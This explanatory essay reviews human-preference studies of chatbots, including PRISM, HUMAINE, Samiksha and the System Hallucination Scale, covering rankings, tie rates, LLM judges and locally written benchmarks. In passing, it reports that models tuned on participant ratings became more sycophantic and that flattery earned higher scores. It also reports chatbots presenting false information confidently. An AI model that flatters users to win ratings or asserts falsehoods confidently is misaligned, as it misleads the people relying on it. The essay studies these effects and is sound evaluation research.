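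Participants' backgrounds and the instructions they received together explained an average of 3% of the variation in whether a prompt belonged to a given topic, with a high of 11% for relationships. These percentages understate the effects, because this statistic is usually low when the outcome is rare. Only 2% of prompts were about abortion, for example. Still, knowing someone's age, gender, region, ethnicity and religion would help little in guessing what they would ask.

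Kirk and colleagues also looked for much tighter groups of prompts, called local neighbourhoods. One of the larger ones contains 23 slightly different ways of asking for an opinion on the Israel–Palestine conflict. For each neighbourhood, they compared the mix of genders, ages, ethnicities, religions and regions among the people who wrote the prompts with the mix expected in a random group of the same size. In 84% of neighbourhoods, the writers were at least as mixed as chance would predict. For example, of the fourteen people who asked whether God exists, seven were religious and seven were not.

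This is good evidence that people from different backgrounds ask some of the same questions, but weaker evidence that background doesn't affect what they ask. The neighbourhoods averaged fewer than four prompts, and it is hard for such a small group to look clearly less mixed than chance. The comparison also used a 99% interval, so chance alone should produce far fewer exceptions than the 16% found. Some of the exceptions are easy to understand, such as American gun laws, Scottish independence and indigenous treaties in New Zealand. The 273 neighbourhoods contained only roughly 1,000 prompts, so about seven in eight prompts had no close match from another participant.

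### The model rankings

To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues turned the scores on opening answers into head-to-head results, counting gaps of less than about five points as ties. They combined these results using a method related to PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. The method follows a hypothetical user who starts with one model and keeps meeting randomly chosen challengers. Each time, the user switches with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. A model's score is the long-run share of time the user spends with it. With only two models, if A beat B 60% of the time, A would score 0.6 and B 0.4.

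Cohere's Command won 71% of its comparisons on average, more than any other model. The ranking changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversy and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. The ranking also changed with the participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans than overall, Llama 2's smallest version fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa.

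The regional results are uncertain. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of 100 participants, the results varied so much that no model in the top ten clearly stood out. The Asian results came from at most 60 people and the African results from at most 118, and in groups of that size a move of seven places could easily be due to chance. The differences between conversation types are more reliable because each type had more than 2,000 conversations.

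The ranking also differed from that of Chatbot Arena, the public voting website. When Kirk and colleagues applied their own method to the Arena's votes, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better there than in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did significantly worse, so the ranking formula does not explain the difference. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the prompts may explain it, since people used the Arena for more coding and other practical tasks. They also suggest that PRISM's participants were more varied and had different incentives, as they were paid. Participants might even have given an entertaining or offensive model a high score because they wanted to keep talking to it.

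Style was another possible cause. After reading contests between Command and the GPT-4 models, Kirk and colleagues tested how several features related to scores across all the answers. Answers tended to score higher if they were longer, used numbered lists or ended with a question. They tended to score lower if they reminded the user that the model was an AI without opinions, and lower still if they were refusals. Because so many prompts in the study began "do you think", this would lower a cautious model's scores. But these features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

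That analysis compared answers to different prompts by different people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 29,347 opening answers only with others that the same participant had received to the same prompt. Length, formatting and refusals were still linked to the ratings at least as strongly as measures of the qualities the survey asked about, such as factual content. If longer answers tend to get higher ratings, the 50-word limit may have unintentionally put models that obeyed it at a disadvantage in the rankings against models that ignored it.

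Participants may also reward traits that aren't good for them. In the follow-up, two of the four models had extra training on the original PRISM ratings. Participants preferred both to the model they were built from, but both were also more sycophantic, meaning they flattered and agreed with people too readily. Across all four models, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with participant ratings about two points higher out of 100, after allowing for length and other traits. Specific, tailored advice was associated with ratings about five points higher.

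### Who picks the model for everyone else

Kirk and colleagues used their UK and US samples to simulate a panel choosing the only model a company can offer. They drew a panel, found the model its members rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everyone in the sample. They repeated this many times with random panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100, and with panels of 100 drawn only from men, from White people or from people aged 45 and over.

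Small panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. A panel of 10 can be swayed by one or two unusual members, or by which models its members happened to see. In the US sample, all-male panels also tended to choose worse for the population as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. All-White panels appeared to choose slightly better overall than representative panels, but worse for people who weren't White. A company that looked only at the overall average would have seen no reason to object to an all-White panel.

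No model came close to pleasing everybody. The most popular model in the US sample was a participant's favourite about 45% of the time when its answer was shown. With four answers on the screen, chance would give 25%. Its share of first choices would be lower if participants had compared all 21 models, because some who picked it would have preferred a model they didn't see.

The simulation probably makes panels of 100 look better than they would be in practice. Each national sample had only a few hundred people, so a panel of 100 contained a large share of the people whose satisfaction it was supposed to predict. A company choosing for millions of users would not have that advantage.

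### Separating people from their topics

Because participants chose what to write about, a difference between two groups' ratings may come from their questions instead of their tastes. Suppose everyone would rate a model's recipes at 80 and its answers on abortion at 50. If Americans ask about each topic half the time, the model averages 65 in the US. If people elsewhere ask about abortion only a tenth of the time, it averages 77 there. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the choice of topic, but it looks like a cultural difference in what people want from a chatbot.

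A company choosing a model wants to know whether its American users will be satisfied with the answers to their own questions, so it doesn't need to know whether groups differ in taste or in what they ask. The results of the panel simulation are useful in the same way, whatever causes the differences between men and women. But the cause matters to someone who concludes that Americans and Africans want models to behave differently, or who trains a separate model for each group.

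Kirk and colleagues recognised the problem and tried to correct for it in several ways. For the rankings, they used only participants with equal numbers of conversations of each type, which left 6,669 conversations. This prevents one group from having more controversy-guided conversations than another, but what counts as controversial still varies by country. They also compared men's and women's average scores for the same model on the same topic, though many of these comparisons involved only a few people.

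As its closest control, the PRISM study looked for cases in which different people had asked almost the same question and received almost the same answer. It found 124 under its strictest definition, and the scores still varied by an average of 36 points. Three people who asked whether God exists got the one-word answer "yes" from the same model, and gave it 71, 17 and 17. These cases show that people disagree about identical answers, but they can't show how much of the difference between regions comes from taste, because many of the exact matches were greetings and people who type the same words as somebody else aren't a random sample.

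Chen and colleagues' approach avoids this problem, though for a different question, because the answers each participant chose between for a given prompt share both a topic and a rater. They tested whether knowing more about a participant helped to predict which answer that person would choose in conversations held out for testing. This knowledge improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while improving the general prediction model, which treated everyone alike, added 1.11 points. This suggests that much of what can be learned from PRISM about good answers is common to most of its participants.

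Individual taste may still matter. Chen and colleagues also found that participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, and that those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight. But each person typically had only six conversations, too few to measure their taste well.

The follow-up experiment produced a similar result with new conversations. Of the two specially trained models, one learned from everyone's PRISM ratings together, and the other also had settings fitted to each participant. When all the models answered the same opening prompt, participants chose the individually fitted one 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%. Their ratings differed by about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale.

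Kirk, Liu and colleagues point out that topic may still have had an effect. People who want different things often ask about different things, so a model trained on everyone's ratings can learn what people who ask about religion, for example, tend to like. If participants returned to the subjects they had chosen two years earlier, the pooled model may have been partly tailored to them already. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though people may be inclined to agree with their own words.

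*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) separated the rater from the question in another way, by having outsiders rate the answers in a selection of PRISM conversations. Their scores averaged within half a point of those from the people who had asked the questions. On average, then, the original participants did not rate answers more kindly or harshly because they had written the prompts. Similar averages could still hide a lot of disagreement about particular answers, and an outsider may miss things that only the prompt's author knows. To find out whether Americans and Africans want different models, researchers would need people from both places to rate answers to each other's prompts.

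Language models are less convincing substitutes for the original raters. In PRISM, participants scored the answers they chose 81.7 on average and the rest 54.1, a gap of about 28 points. When Kawano and colleagues had an LLM judge score the same answers, the gap was about 5 points. Part of the difference could be because the judge used only a narrow part of the scale, which would matter less if it still ranked the answers correctly.

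To test the order directly, the follow-up had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the four models after reading that person's conversations. Its rankings gave almost the same overall estimates of the models' strength, but with the top two swapped. It identified the individual participant's favourite in only 40% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing and 69% for the participant's own ratings.

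## The HUMAINE study of freely chosen topics

PRISM steered about three in five conversations towards values or controversy. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by Nora Petrova, Andrew Gordon and Enzo Blindow, reports a larger study in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. The method, called HUMAINE, let participants choose any subject and asked which of two models they preferred, instead of having them score each answer.

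All three authors work for Prolific, the panel company that supplied the participants. Prolific also sells human ratings to AI developers, and Sinha (2025) says in a company product update that its customers include frontier labs. The company therefore gains if people conclude that automated benchmarks aren't enough. The votes are public, so anyone can redo the analysis.

### One message to two models

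According to Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a write-up of the first results, participants were told to choose "ANY topic, problem, or question" relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. Each message they typed went to two anonymous models, whose answers appeared side by side. They could vote after three turns, though the median conversation lasted six. An LLM checked for one-word messages and other signs of low effort, and participants who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the total, had to leave.

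Each participant then answered five questions, choosing one model or a tie each time:

- **Core task performance and reasoning:** which model did the job better and reasoned more soundly.
- **Communication style and presentation:** which had the better language, tone, personality and level of detail.
- **Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness:** which handled the flow of the conversation better.
- **Trust, ethics and safety:** which was more reliable, transparent, ethical and safe.
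- **Overall winner:** which was better, all things considered.

The first four came from a pilot in which 514 Americans did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or choosing gifts, and rated the models on 30 scales. Many of the ratings were correlated. Ratings of how well a model did the task, reasoned and adapted were so closely correlated that the researchers couldn't treat these as separate qualities. Ratings of trust and safety were somewhat less correlated with the rest.

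Petrova and colleagues sent both models the same messages because separate conversations would have diverged. If one model gives a short fact and the other a long tutorial, the participant will ask each a different follow-up question, and the final vote will compare two different conversations. But sharing messages can hide a model's failure to request missing information. Suppose Ruth types her question about what to tell her father, and only the first model's reply includes a question about who Danny is. Her explanation goes to both models, so the second can now give an equally good answer. She may still give the first model credit for its question. In real use, though, she might never have told the second model that Danny was dead.

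The study collected 119,890 votes, five for each of 23,978 comparisons, which is barely more than one comparison per participant. Nearly every comparison therefore has a different topic and a different participant, who both chose the topic and rated the answers. This works for averaging over many situations, but it can't show how much two people would disagree about the same answers.

### What people chose to write about

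GPT-4.1 sorted the conversations by type of task and by subject. It labelled 71.5% as information seeking and 10.5% as personal advice. Project planning, technical assistance and decision support each made up less than 3%. Health was the most common subject at 12.9%, followed by sports (8.8%), technology (8.1%), cooking and food (7.6%) and creative arts (7.5%).

These figures are less precise than they look. The LLM judge had to choose one of 17 task types, including "information seeking", "research", "tutoring explanation" and "learning education", and a question about how vaccines work could fit any of those four. The researchers also showed it an example output with "information seeking" as the task type, which may have biased it towards that label. For subjects, they gave it a list of 20, but it didn't keep to the list and returned 41. They report testing the judge internally but give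 no rate of agreement with human labels.

A later count gave different results. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that Prolific had classified 116,000 conversations by June 2026. About half were information seeking, and another large share were personal advice and decision support. People may have started asking chatbots for more advice, or the classifier may have changed. Technical assistance was under 3% in both counts.

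Even at 10.5%, personal advice accounts for roughly 2,500 comparisons, far more than most researcher-designed tests of advice contain. But 28 models make 378 possible pairs, so each pair has fewer than seven of those comparisons on average. That is very little data for judging which model gives the best advice on family dilemmas.

### From votes to a ranking

The researchers ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. The Bradley–Terry part, which dates from 1952, gives each competitor a skill and works out the chance of a win from the difference between two skills. The Davidson part adds a third outcome, a tie. If model A has an advantage of η (eta) over model B, and ν (nu) is a parameter for how readily people call a tie on the question at hand, the three probabilities are

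A wins = e^η ÷ Z

tie = ν ÷ Z

B wins = e^−η ÷ Z

where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν, so that they add up to one.

For an advantage of 0.5, e^0.5 is 1.649 and e^−0.5 is 0.607. The table compares two values of ν that reproduce the highest and lowest tie rates in the study at this advantage.

| | ν = 0.25 | ν = 4.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 2.505 | 6.445 |
| A wins | 66% | 26% |
| Tie | 10% | 65% |
| B wins | 24% | 9% |

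Among people who pick a side, A wins 73% of the time in both columns, because ν doesn't affect how those votes split, but ν does affect a model's score. The leaderboard awards one point for a win and half a point for a tie, so A's expected score is 0.71 when ties are rare and 0.58 when they are common. Frequent ties pull every model's score towards half a point per match. They also leave less evidence for ranking the models, since 100 comparisons yield 90 votes for one side or the other in the left column and only 35 in the right.

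The researchers recruited separately for 22 groups so that they could see how preferences differ: three age bands in each country, four ethnic groups in each, three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Every model has a baseline skill, plus an adjustment for each age band, ethnic group and political group. For a given participant,

η = (A's baseline skill − B's baseline skill) + 0.58 × (A's total adjustment − B's total adjustment)

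The 0.58 is 1/√3, which keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The adjustments shrink towards zero for any trait that shows no consistent pattern, so a few odd votes in a small group don't look like a difference in taste.

Suppose A's baseline skill is 0.4 higher than B's, and A's age adjustment, relative to B's, is 0.3 for people aged 18 to 34, zero for those 35 to 54 and −0.3 for those 55 and over. If we ignore ethnicity and politics, A's advantage is 0.57 among the youngest and 0.23 among the oldest. With ν at 0.25, A wins 69% of comparisons with the youngest participants and 55% with the oldest.

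After estimating all this, the researchers use census weights to average the adjustments, following the principle of post-stratification. If the three age bands make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, the average adjustment is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.03. A's advantage in the whole population is then about 0.38, and it wins 61% of the time. The weighting barely changes the result because the adjustments for the young and the old nearly cancel out, so the headline figure doesn't show the 14-point gap between the two groups.

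The weights correct for each trait separately, treating an older Conservative voter's preferences as the sum of an "older" effect and a "Conservative" effect. The researchers checked this assumption using tie rates. Combinations of traits explained only 7% of the variation between age and political groups in the US, but almost half of the variation between political and ethnic groups in the UK, where some combinations were very small (such as 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK). Tie rates give little evidence of whether particular combinations of people prefer different models. The adjustment also leaves out education, income and gender, and it can't correct for whatever makes people sign up for paid online studies.

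### Differences by age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's V3 came second, and many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. The ranking depended a lot on who was voting, and this result is more lasting because all of the models are now old.

To measure this, Petrova and colleagues took each model's rank within a group, subtracted its overall rank and averaged the sizes of the differences. The average was 2.8 places for age, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

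Some of this movement is probably noise. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model. Bhatia says of newer models on the same leaderboard that roughly 1,100 comparisons are enough to place a model in a tier but not to determine its exact rank. Where models have similar scores, a small change can also move one by several places. But noise affects the figures for politics and ethnicity too, and the analysis shrinks inconsistent differences, so the larger figure for age is hard to dismiss. The order of politics and ethnicity is much less certain, because Prolific's write-up of the first results described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and between political groups as low, the reverse of the order in the paper.

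As in PRISM, the gap might come from topics rather than taste, since younger people may have asked about things that Magistral handled well. Researchers could test this by comparing age groups within a single subject, such as health, and Prolific has said it plans to study how topics interact with demographics.

Older participants also called more ties. The tie rate on overall winner was 9.7% among participants aged 18 to 34 and 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. On task performance it rose from 32% to 39%, while on communication style it was between 17% and 20% in every age group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should be able to do. The pattern could also arise if the age groups chose different topics.

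### The gap with designed benchmarks

When the paper came out, the top-ranked model in HUMAINE was only 13th on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a suite of researcher-designed benchmarks from Stanford University. Petrova and colleagues call the disparity dramatic and see it as a sign of the gap between technical accuracy and human preference.

One model's rank on two leaderboards is weak evidence, because the leaderboards didn't cover the same set of models and a model can rank below twelve others by small margins. A correlation across all the models on both would have been more informative.

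Later results make the general point more convincing. By July 2026 the leaderboard had 54 models, with Google's models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 among the leaders. OpenAI had just released its GPT-5.6 family, which did very well on coding and security benchmarks. Bhatia reports that its three versions, Terra, Luna and Sol, came 27th, 36th and 38th. Earlier OpenAI models built mainly for reasoning were in the bottom third, while GPT-5.2 Chat, which OpenAI had tuned for conversation, came 11th. A pattern across so many models from one company is unlikely to be due to chance.

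The cause of the gap is still unclear, because HUMAINE differs from a technical benchmark in both its prompts and its scoring. Hardly anyone in HUMAINE asked for help with code, so a model's coding skill rarely affected the votes. Participants also voted for the model they preferred, whereas technical benchmarks usually check for a right answer. To separate the effects of prompts and scoring, researchers could have participants vote on answers to the benchmark's prompts, or have experts check the accuracy of answers to participants' prompts.

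### Why most people called trust a tie

Participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on overall winner in only 10%. So in at least 55% of all comparisons, participants picked an overall winner after calling a tie on trust, ethics and safety. The overall ranking therefore can't be used as a ranking on ethics or safety, because most of the choices behind it came from people who had just seen no difference on those qualities.

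A low tie rate doesn't by itself show that a question is good, since someone who chose by tossing a coin would never report a tie. In the worked example, with ν at 0.25, two exactly equal models would tie only 11% of the time, because people who have spent fifteen minutes comparing two chatbots usually name a favourite when asked. The overall votes are informative because they produce a fairly stable order at the top. The order from the votes on trust has been less stable. In Prolific's first results, xAI's Grok 3 had a small edge on trust, though Prolific warned readers not to make much of it. In the paper, which added one more model and about 12% more comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on all five questions.

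The researchers' software favoured pairs of models whose outcome was uncertain, which may well raise the number of ties. But participants answered all five questions about the same pairs, so the pairing doesn't explain the 65%.

Prolific suggested that the leading models might have reached a similar standard of safety. If so, a tie is the right result. Results from designed scenarios make it doubtful that models in general are so similar. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues put ten models through simulated conversations designed to bring out specific helpful or harmful behaviours, and an LLM judge scored the results. The models' scores for avoiding harmful behaviour spanned 38.6 points, compared with 15.9 for helpful behaviour. The benchmark's definition of harm is broad and includes failing to support a user's own learning,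 and results from ten models can't establish how similar HUMAINE's 28 are. But they suggest that models can differ a great deal in ways that an ordinary chat doesn't reveal. For example, two models might treat a suicidal teenager very differently and still give equally harmless answers about marathon training.

Petrova and colleagues favour the explanation that freely chosen topics don't consistently bring these qualities out. The mix of topics supports this. Most participants were looking something up, often about sport, food or technology, and a request for a curry recipe gives a model few chances to behave unethically. The questionnaire made the problem worse because it gave participants no way to say that a quality hadn't come up. A participant who thought both models were equally ethical and one who thought ethics was irrelevant to the conversation would both have chosen a tie.

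This explanation works well for ethics and safety but less well for trust. The question also covered reliability, which matters whenever somebody asks for a fact, and most of these participants were asking for facts. Health was the most common subject, and most people would say it matters whether health advice is reliable. But a person who asks because they don't know the answer is poorly placed to judge which of two confident answers is right. Prolific hoped participants would write about things they knew well, but people seeking information usually ask about the parts they don't know.

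The other tie rates fit this idea. Among the four questions about particular qualities, participants called the fewest ties on communication style, which anyone can judge by reading, and more on task performance, which takes some knowledge to judge. They called the most on trust, which may require checking the answers against another source. However, the models' answers could also have been more alike in quality than in style. Bhatia reports that about four in ten votes on task performance were still ties in 2026, and thinks this is because most models can now handle everyday questions competently.

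An automated judge that read the conversations placed all three versions of GPT-5.6 in the top five of 54 for how trustworthy their assertions were, but participants ranked them 19th, 33rd and 34th on trust and ethics. The judge may have detected careful wording that participants missed, or participants may have put more trust in warmer and fuller answers. The judge may also be wrong. In any case, the participants' ranks don't mean much, because Bhatia says most match-ups on this question were close to a coin flip.

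The public data could help distinguish between these explanations. If the models were equally trustworthy, the 35% of votes that weren't ties should split about evenly within each pair of models. If the models differed in trustworthiness but trust came up only occasionally, those votes should consistently favour the same models, and ties should be less common in conversations about health or money than in those about sport. If ties were equally common across these topics, the explanation based on topics would look weaker, and the difficulty of judging reliability would look more important.

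### Specialised scenarios

Petrova and colleagues conclude that researchers need specialised scenarios to measure these qualities. They propose keeping the comparison of two models but giving participants scenarios that involve sensitive subjects, ethical boundaries or high-stakes requests for advice. This would deal with the lack of relevant conversations. Researchers could give hundreds of people Ruth's dilemma and ask which model treated her and her father better. Most would probably have an opinion, but the result wouldn't show how often people bring such problems to a chatbot.

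More specialised scenarios are not enough to make the ratings reliable. If two models disagree about whether someone can safely take two medicines together, the high stakes don't make it easier for a member of the public to tell which is right. The study needs raters who know the answer. Prolific seems to have moved in this direction, since its *Leaderboards* page now lists a separate health evaluation in which the public judges models' health advice and practising clinicians check it.

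Petrova later designed 904 scenarios with John Burden, another Prolific researcher, for *Pressure Reveals Character*. The scenarios test qualities such as honesty, safety and non-manipulation by giving models conflicting instructions or increasing the pressure over several turns. LLM judges scored the 24 models, so the study doesn't show whether members of the public would declare fewer ties when the scenario makes ethics matter. Researchers could find out by putting some of these scenarios into HUMAINE's two-model interface, with a separate button for "didn't come up".

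Prolific still ranks models on trust using freely chosen topics. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro's "trust score" had risen to 69%, from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score is the estimated probability that a model ranks first on trust, not the share of people who trusted it. A model can have a good chance of ranking first and still win few comparisons outright, as in the worked example where 65% of comparisons are ties and the better model wins only 26%.

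## Communities writing questions from local knowledge

Many participants in HUMAINE probably couldn't check the answers they voted on. Other researchers have recruited people for what they already know. Some participants know a subject, such as Austrian forestry law, well enough to catch a chatbot's mistakes. Others have local knowledge, such as which remedies the neighbours recommend, what the clinic charges and what a family will put up with.

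The Collective Intelligence Project, which works to give the public more say in how AI is tested, bases its argument for local knowledge in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* on one example. A woman in India whose husband sometimes hits her asks a chatbot, in a mix of Hindi and English, how she can stay safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English, citing a section of the domestic violence law and naming the official she can complain to. The reply is correct, but it ignores her wish to keep him out of jail. A better reply would give her the number of a confidential helpline, or explain that a court can order her husband not to hurt her without jailing him.

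The woman knows what she needs to avoid, but the better answers draw on the experience of helpline counsellors and legal organisations. Many people in her position won't have heard of such court orders, so they could write a question that no researcher would think of and still not recognise the best answer.

### How Samiksha gathered its questions

Hamna and colleagues piloted a project called Samiksha between June and August 2025. Their partners included Karya, which pays people in low-income communities in India for digital work. They first interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. They asked what people want to know and what a safe, useful answer looks like. They drew eight themes from their notes, including maternal health, chronic conditions and senior care, and added a category for everything else. They wrote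 example questions in Indian English for each theme.

Karya then recruited 15 data workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Each wrote about 50 questions they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, for 10 rupees per question. Coordinators asked for everyday language and enough context, and sent back questions that needed work. This produced 810 questions, 270 in each language, spread evenly over the themes.

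The workers also translated 260 questions from chatbot logs into each of the three languages. Hamna and colleagues left these 780 questions out of the scoring because many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone, and others mentioned medicines or government schemes that don't carry over well from one region to another. The results therefore come entirely from questions that people wrote on request.

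### Exam questions and everyday questions

Many medical benchmarks for India are based on exams. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) includes 29 subjects from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, translated into 16 Indian languages. It presents the medical subjects as a test for chatbots that advise community health workers. *BhashaBench V1* (2025), another exam-based set, acknowledges that it may favour formal education over knowledge gained from experience.

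The table compares Samiksha's questions with MedMCQA, a set of questions in the style of Indian medical entrance exams.

| | MedMCQA | Samiksha pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Multiple choice with an answer key | Open question with no reference answer |
| **Language** | English, with a translated Indian version | Written directly in Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam |
| **Typical content** | A man of 30 has sudden chest pain that spreads to his left arm; name the likeliest diagnosis | The writer has diabetes, doesn't feel like taking medication, and asks how to control it without any |

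Unlike the exam question, which tests whether a model can name a condition, the question about diabetes tests whether it can talk to somebody who is about to do something unwise. Other workers asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue, and whether women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. One asked how to complain about a health centre that asks patients for money. A translated exam would be very unlikely to include this question, and the answer depends on where the person lives.

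Part of the contrast comes from the instructions. Coordinators steered workers away from questions that were generic or sounded like a textbook. In the full-scale study that followed, *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues), language experts rejected such questions. But real users do ask generic questions. One in the chatbot logs reads, in full, "Tell me about implants." Samiksha's questions are good evidence of what people can write about with a coordinator's help, but weaker evidence of how they write to a chatbot on their own.

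A researcher probably wrote the best-known example, although it draws on the organisations' knowledge of their users. Bhat and colleagues use this excellent test question, which begins, "I cannot speak freely with my gynaecologist because she tells my mother everything," to show how Samiksha differs from MedMCQA. In the pilot, it appears among the examples that the researchers had put together from the interviews to guide the workers.

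The examples also influenced what the workers wrote. An example about a snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. Hamna and colleagues point out that not every repeated subject is an error of this kind, since several workers asked about loneliness in old age and may have shared the concern. They also found that the questions tended to be less urgent than those people ask chatbots in practice.

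The civil-society organisations said that users often leave out important details, and that a good answer should start by trying to get them. The pilot couldn't properly test whether models did this, because Samiksha gave each model one message and scored one reply, and the request for context meant that the message usually contained the details already.

### What the raters and the LLM judges saw

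Three models, all now old, answered the 810 questions: Qwen3-235B, the Indian model Sarvam-M and Llama 3.1 405B. The raters were 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions. They marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and explained each mark in a voice note. They also compared the answers in pairs. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M itself, did the same but gave written explanations.

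The LLM judges gave almost everything close to full marks. Hamna and colleagues measured the spread of the scores with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.27 for the human raters and about 0.07 for the LLM judges, so the humans' scores were about four times as spread out relative to their mean.

Hamna and colleagues conclude that the humans were more discerning, because they marked answers down for missing information, small factual errors and awkward language that the judges overlooked. That is plausible, but the wide spread of human scores doesn't establish it on its own, since random ratings would also vary widely. The human scores varied most in Malayalam, which could mean that the models' Malayalam was uneven or that the raters were inconsistent. The raters said they found accuracy hard to judge.

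Across individual answers, the two LLM judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other, but only about 0.13 with the human scores. Inconsistent human ratings would lower the second figure, but probably not by that much. If the correlation between two people rating the same answers were only 0.3, a judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all possible raters would still have a correlation of √0.3, or about 0.55, with any one of them. For noise in the human ratings to bring a perfect judge down to 0.13, the correlation between two people would have to be below 0.02. The judges more likely missed much of what the raters cared about, or used such a narrow range of scores that it barely showed.

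The average scores still put the models in broadly the same order whoever did the scoring, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. With only three models, two random orders would match one time in six, so this agreement is weak support for using LLM judges to rank models. In the paired comparisons, the humans favoured Qwen3, while GPT-4o favoured Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M, as a judge, chose Qwen3 over itself.

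### Eleven languages and the rank of GPT-5

Bhat and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They consulted 14 civil-society organisations and collected 23,785 questions in 11 languages, covering health, law, education and finance. LLM judges scored 17 models, and native speakers made about 150,000 assessments of 14 of them.

They also changed the scoring because of the pilot. Raters now said whether they would trust an answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to look at it, which replaced judging its accuracy. For content and for language, raters ticked any faults on a list, and each scored 3 for no faults, 2 for one, and 1 for two or more. Trust and local knowledge were also scored from 1 to 3, and the overall score was the average of the four. An answer with one fault in its content, two in its language, trust after checking and a full grasp of the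 local context would score (2 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 4 = 2.

OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first with the LLM judges and last with the human raters. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.27. Across the 14 models, the rankings agreed on about 58 of the 91 pairs and disagreed on 33. Bhat and colleagues call GPT-5's result a paradox and suspect that LLM judges favour its style. They found jargon in its answers, along with excessive length, clumsy wording in languages other than English and too little advice suited to India.

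But when people compared two answers side by side, GPT-5 came second of the 14 models, almost level with the winner, Google's Gemma 3, and it came first in Kannada and Telugu. So the human raters' two sets of judgements differed from each other about as much as they differed from the machines' judgements. The list of faults may explain this. A long, thorough answer in stiff Kannada loses marks for its length and wording when someone rates it alone, but it can still be more useful than the thinner answer next to it. The gap in the individual ratings was also fairly small, with GPT-5 0.25 points below the top model on the three-point scale.

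Raters called both answers bad in 23.8% of comparisons and both good in only 0.6%, although the same models averaged 2.57 out of 3 when people rated their answers one at a time. People may be harsher when they compare answers, but the difference is large enough that it is worth checking whether the "both good" and "both bad" labels were recorded correctly.

The raters' comments show their local knowledge more clearly than their rankings do. When asked in Bengali whether it is safe to pay an electricity bill online, one model recommended payment services that operate in Bangladesh. Someone in Kolkata would notice this at once, but a judge that checked only for clarity and relevance might miss it. The mistake is partly understandable, because the question didn't say which country the writer was in and Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh. Bhat and colleagues accept that models can't be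 expected to guess a location, and say that a follow-up question would often be the best reply.

Experts from the civil-society organisations noticed problems that the list of faults didn't cover. One from Nagaland, in India's north-east, objected that the models kept recommending careers in technology, when many young people there hope to move to a city and train in beauty and spa work. Health experts warned against suggesting yoga or home treatments alongside advice to see a doctor, because a frightened patient may use them as a reason to put off the visit.

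### Prompts that the writer can check

In Samiksha, people wrote about situations they knew, but often couldn't verify the answers. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, asked people to write prompts whose answers they could check. The study tested a short questionnaire about hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that are false or unfounded.

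The 193 participants were adults who spoke German or English and had never worked in AI development. Each used two of five chatbots, assigned at random, for 15 minutes apiece. With each chatbot, they had to ask at least three questions on subjects they knew or could easily look up. They also had to set at least three traps, such as a question about a person who doesn't exist. Student experimenters gave examples and helped people who were stuck, but the participants chose their own wording. One asked, "What does the Austrian Forest Act regulate with respect to protective forests?" and another typed "The Earth is a cube."

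After each session, participants rated ten statements, two for each of five qualities. One of each pair was favourable to the chatbot and the other unfavourable. Answers ran from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, and the score for a quality was

score = (rating of the favourable statement − rating of the unfavourable one) ÷ 4

so it could range from −1 to +1. Someone who agrees that the answers were factually reliable (+1) and strongly disagrees that the chatbot often made things up (−2) gives it 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 for accuracy.

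Across 386 sessions, the average scores were 0.34 for accuracy, 0.18 for ease of verifying sources, and 0.09 for what the researchers call deceptiveness, where a higher score means that errors were easier to spot. In 43.8% of sessions, participants agreed that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading way. Half of the required prompts were traps, so these figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

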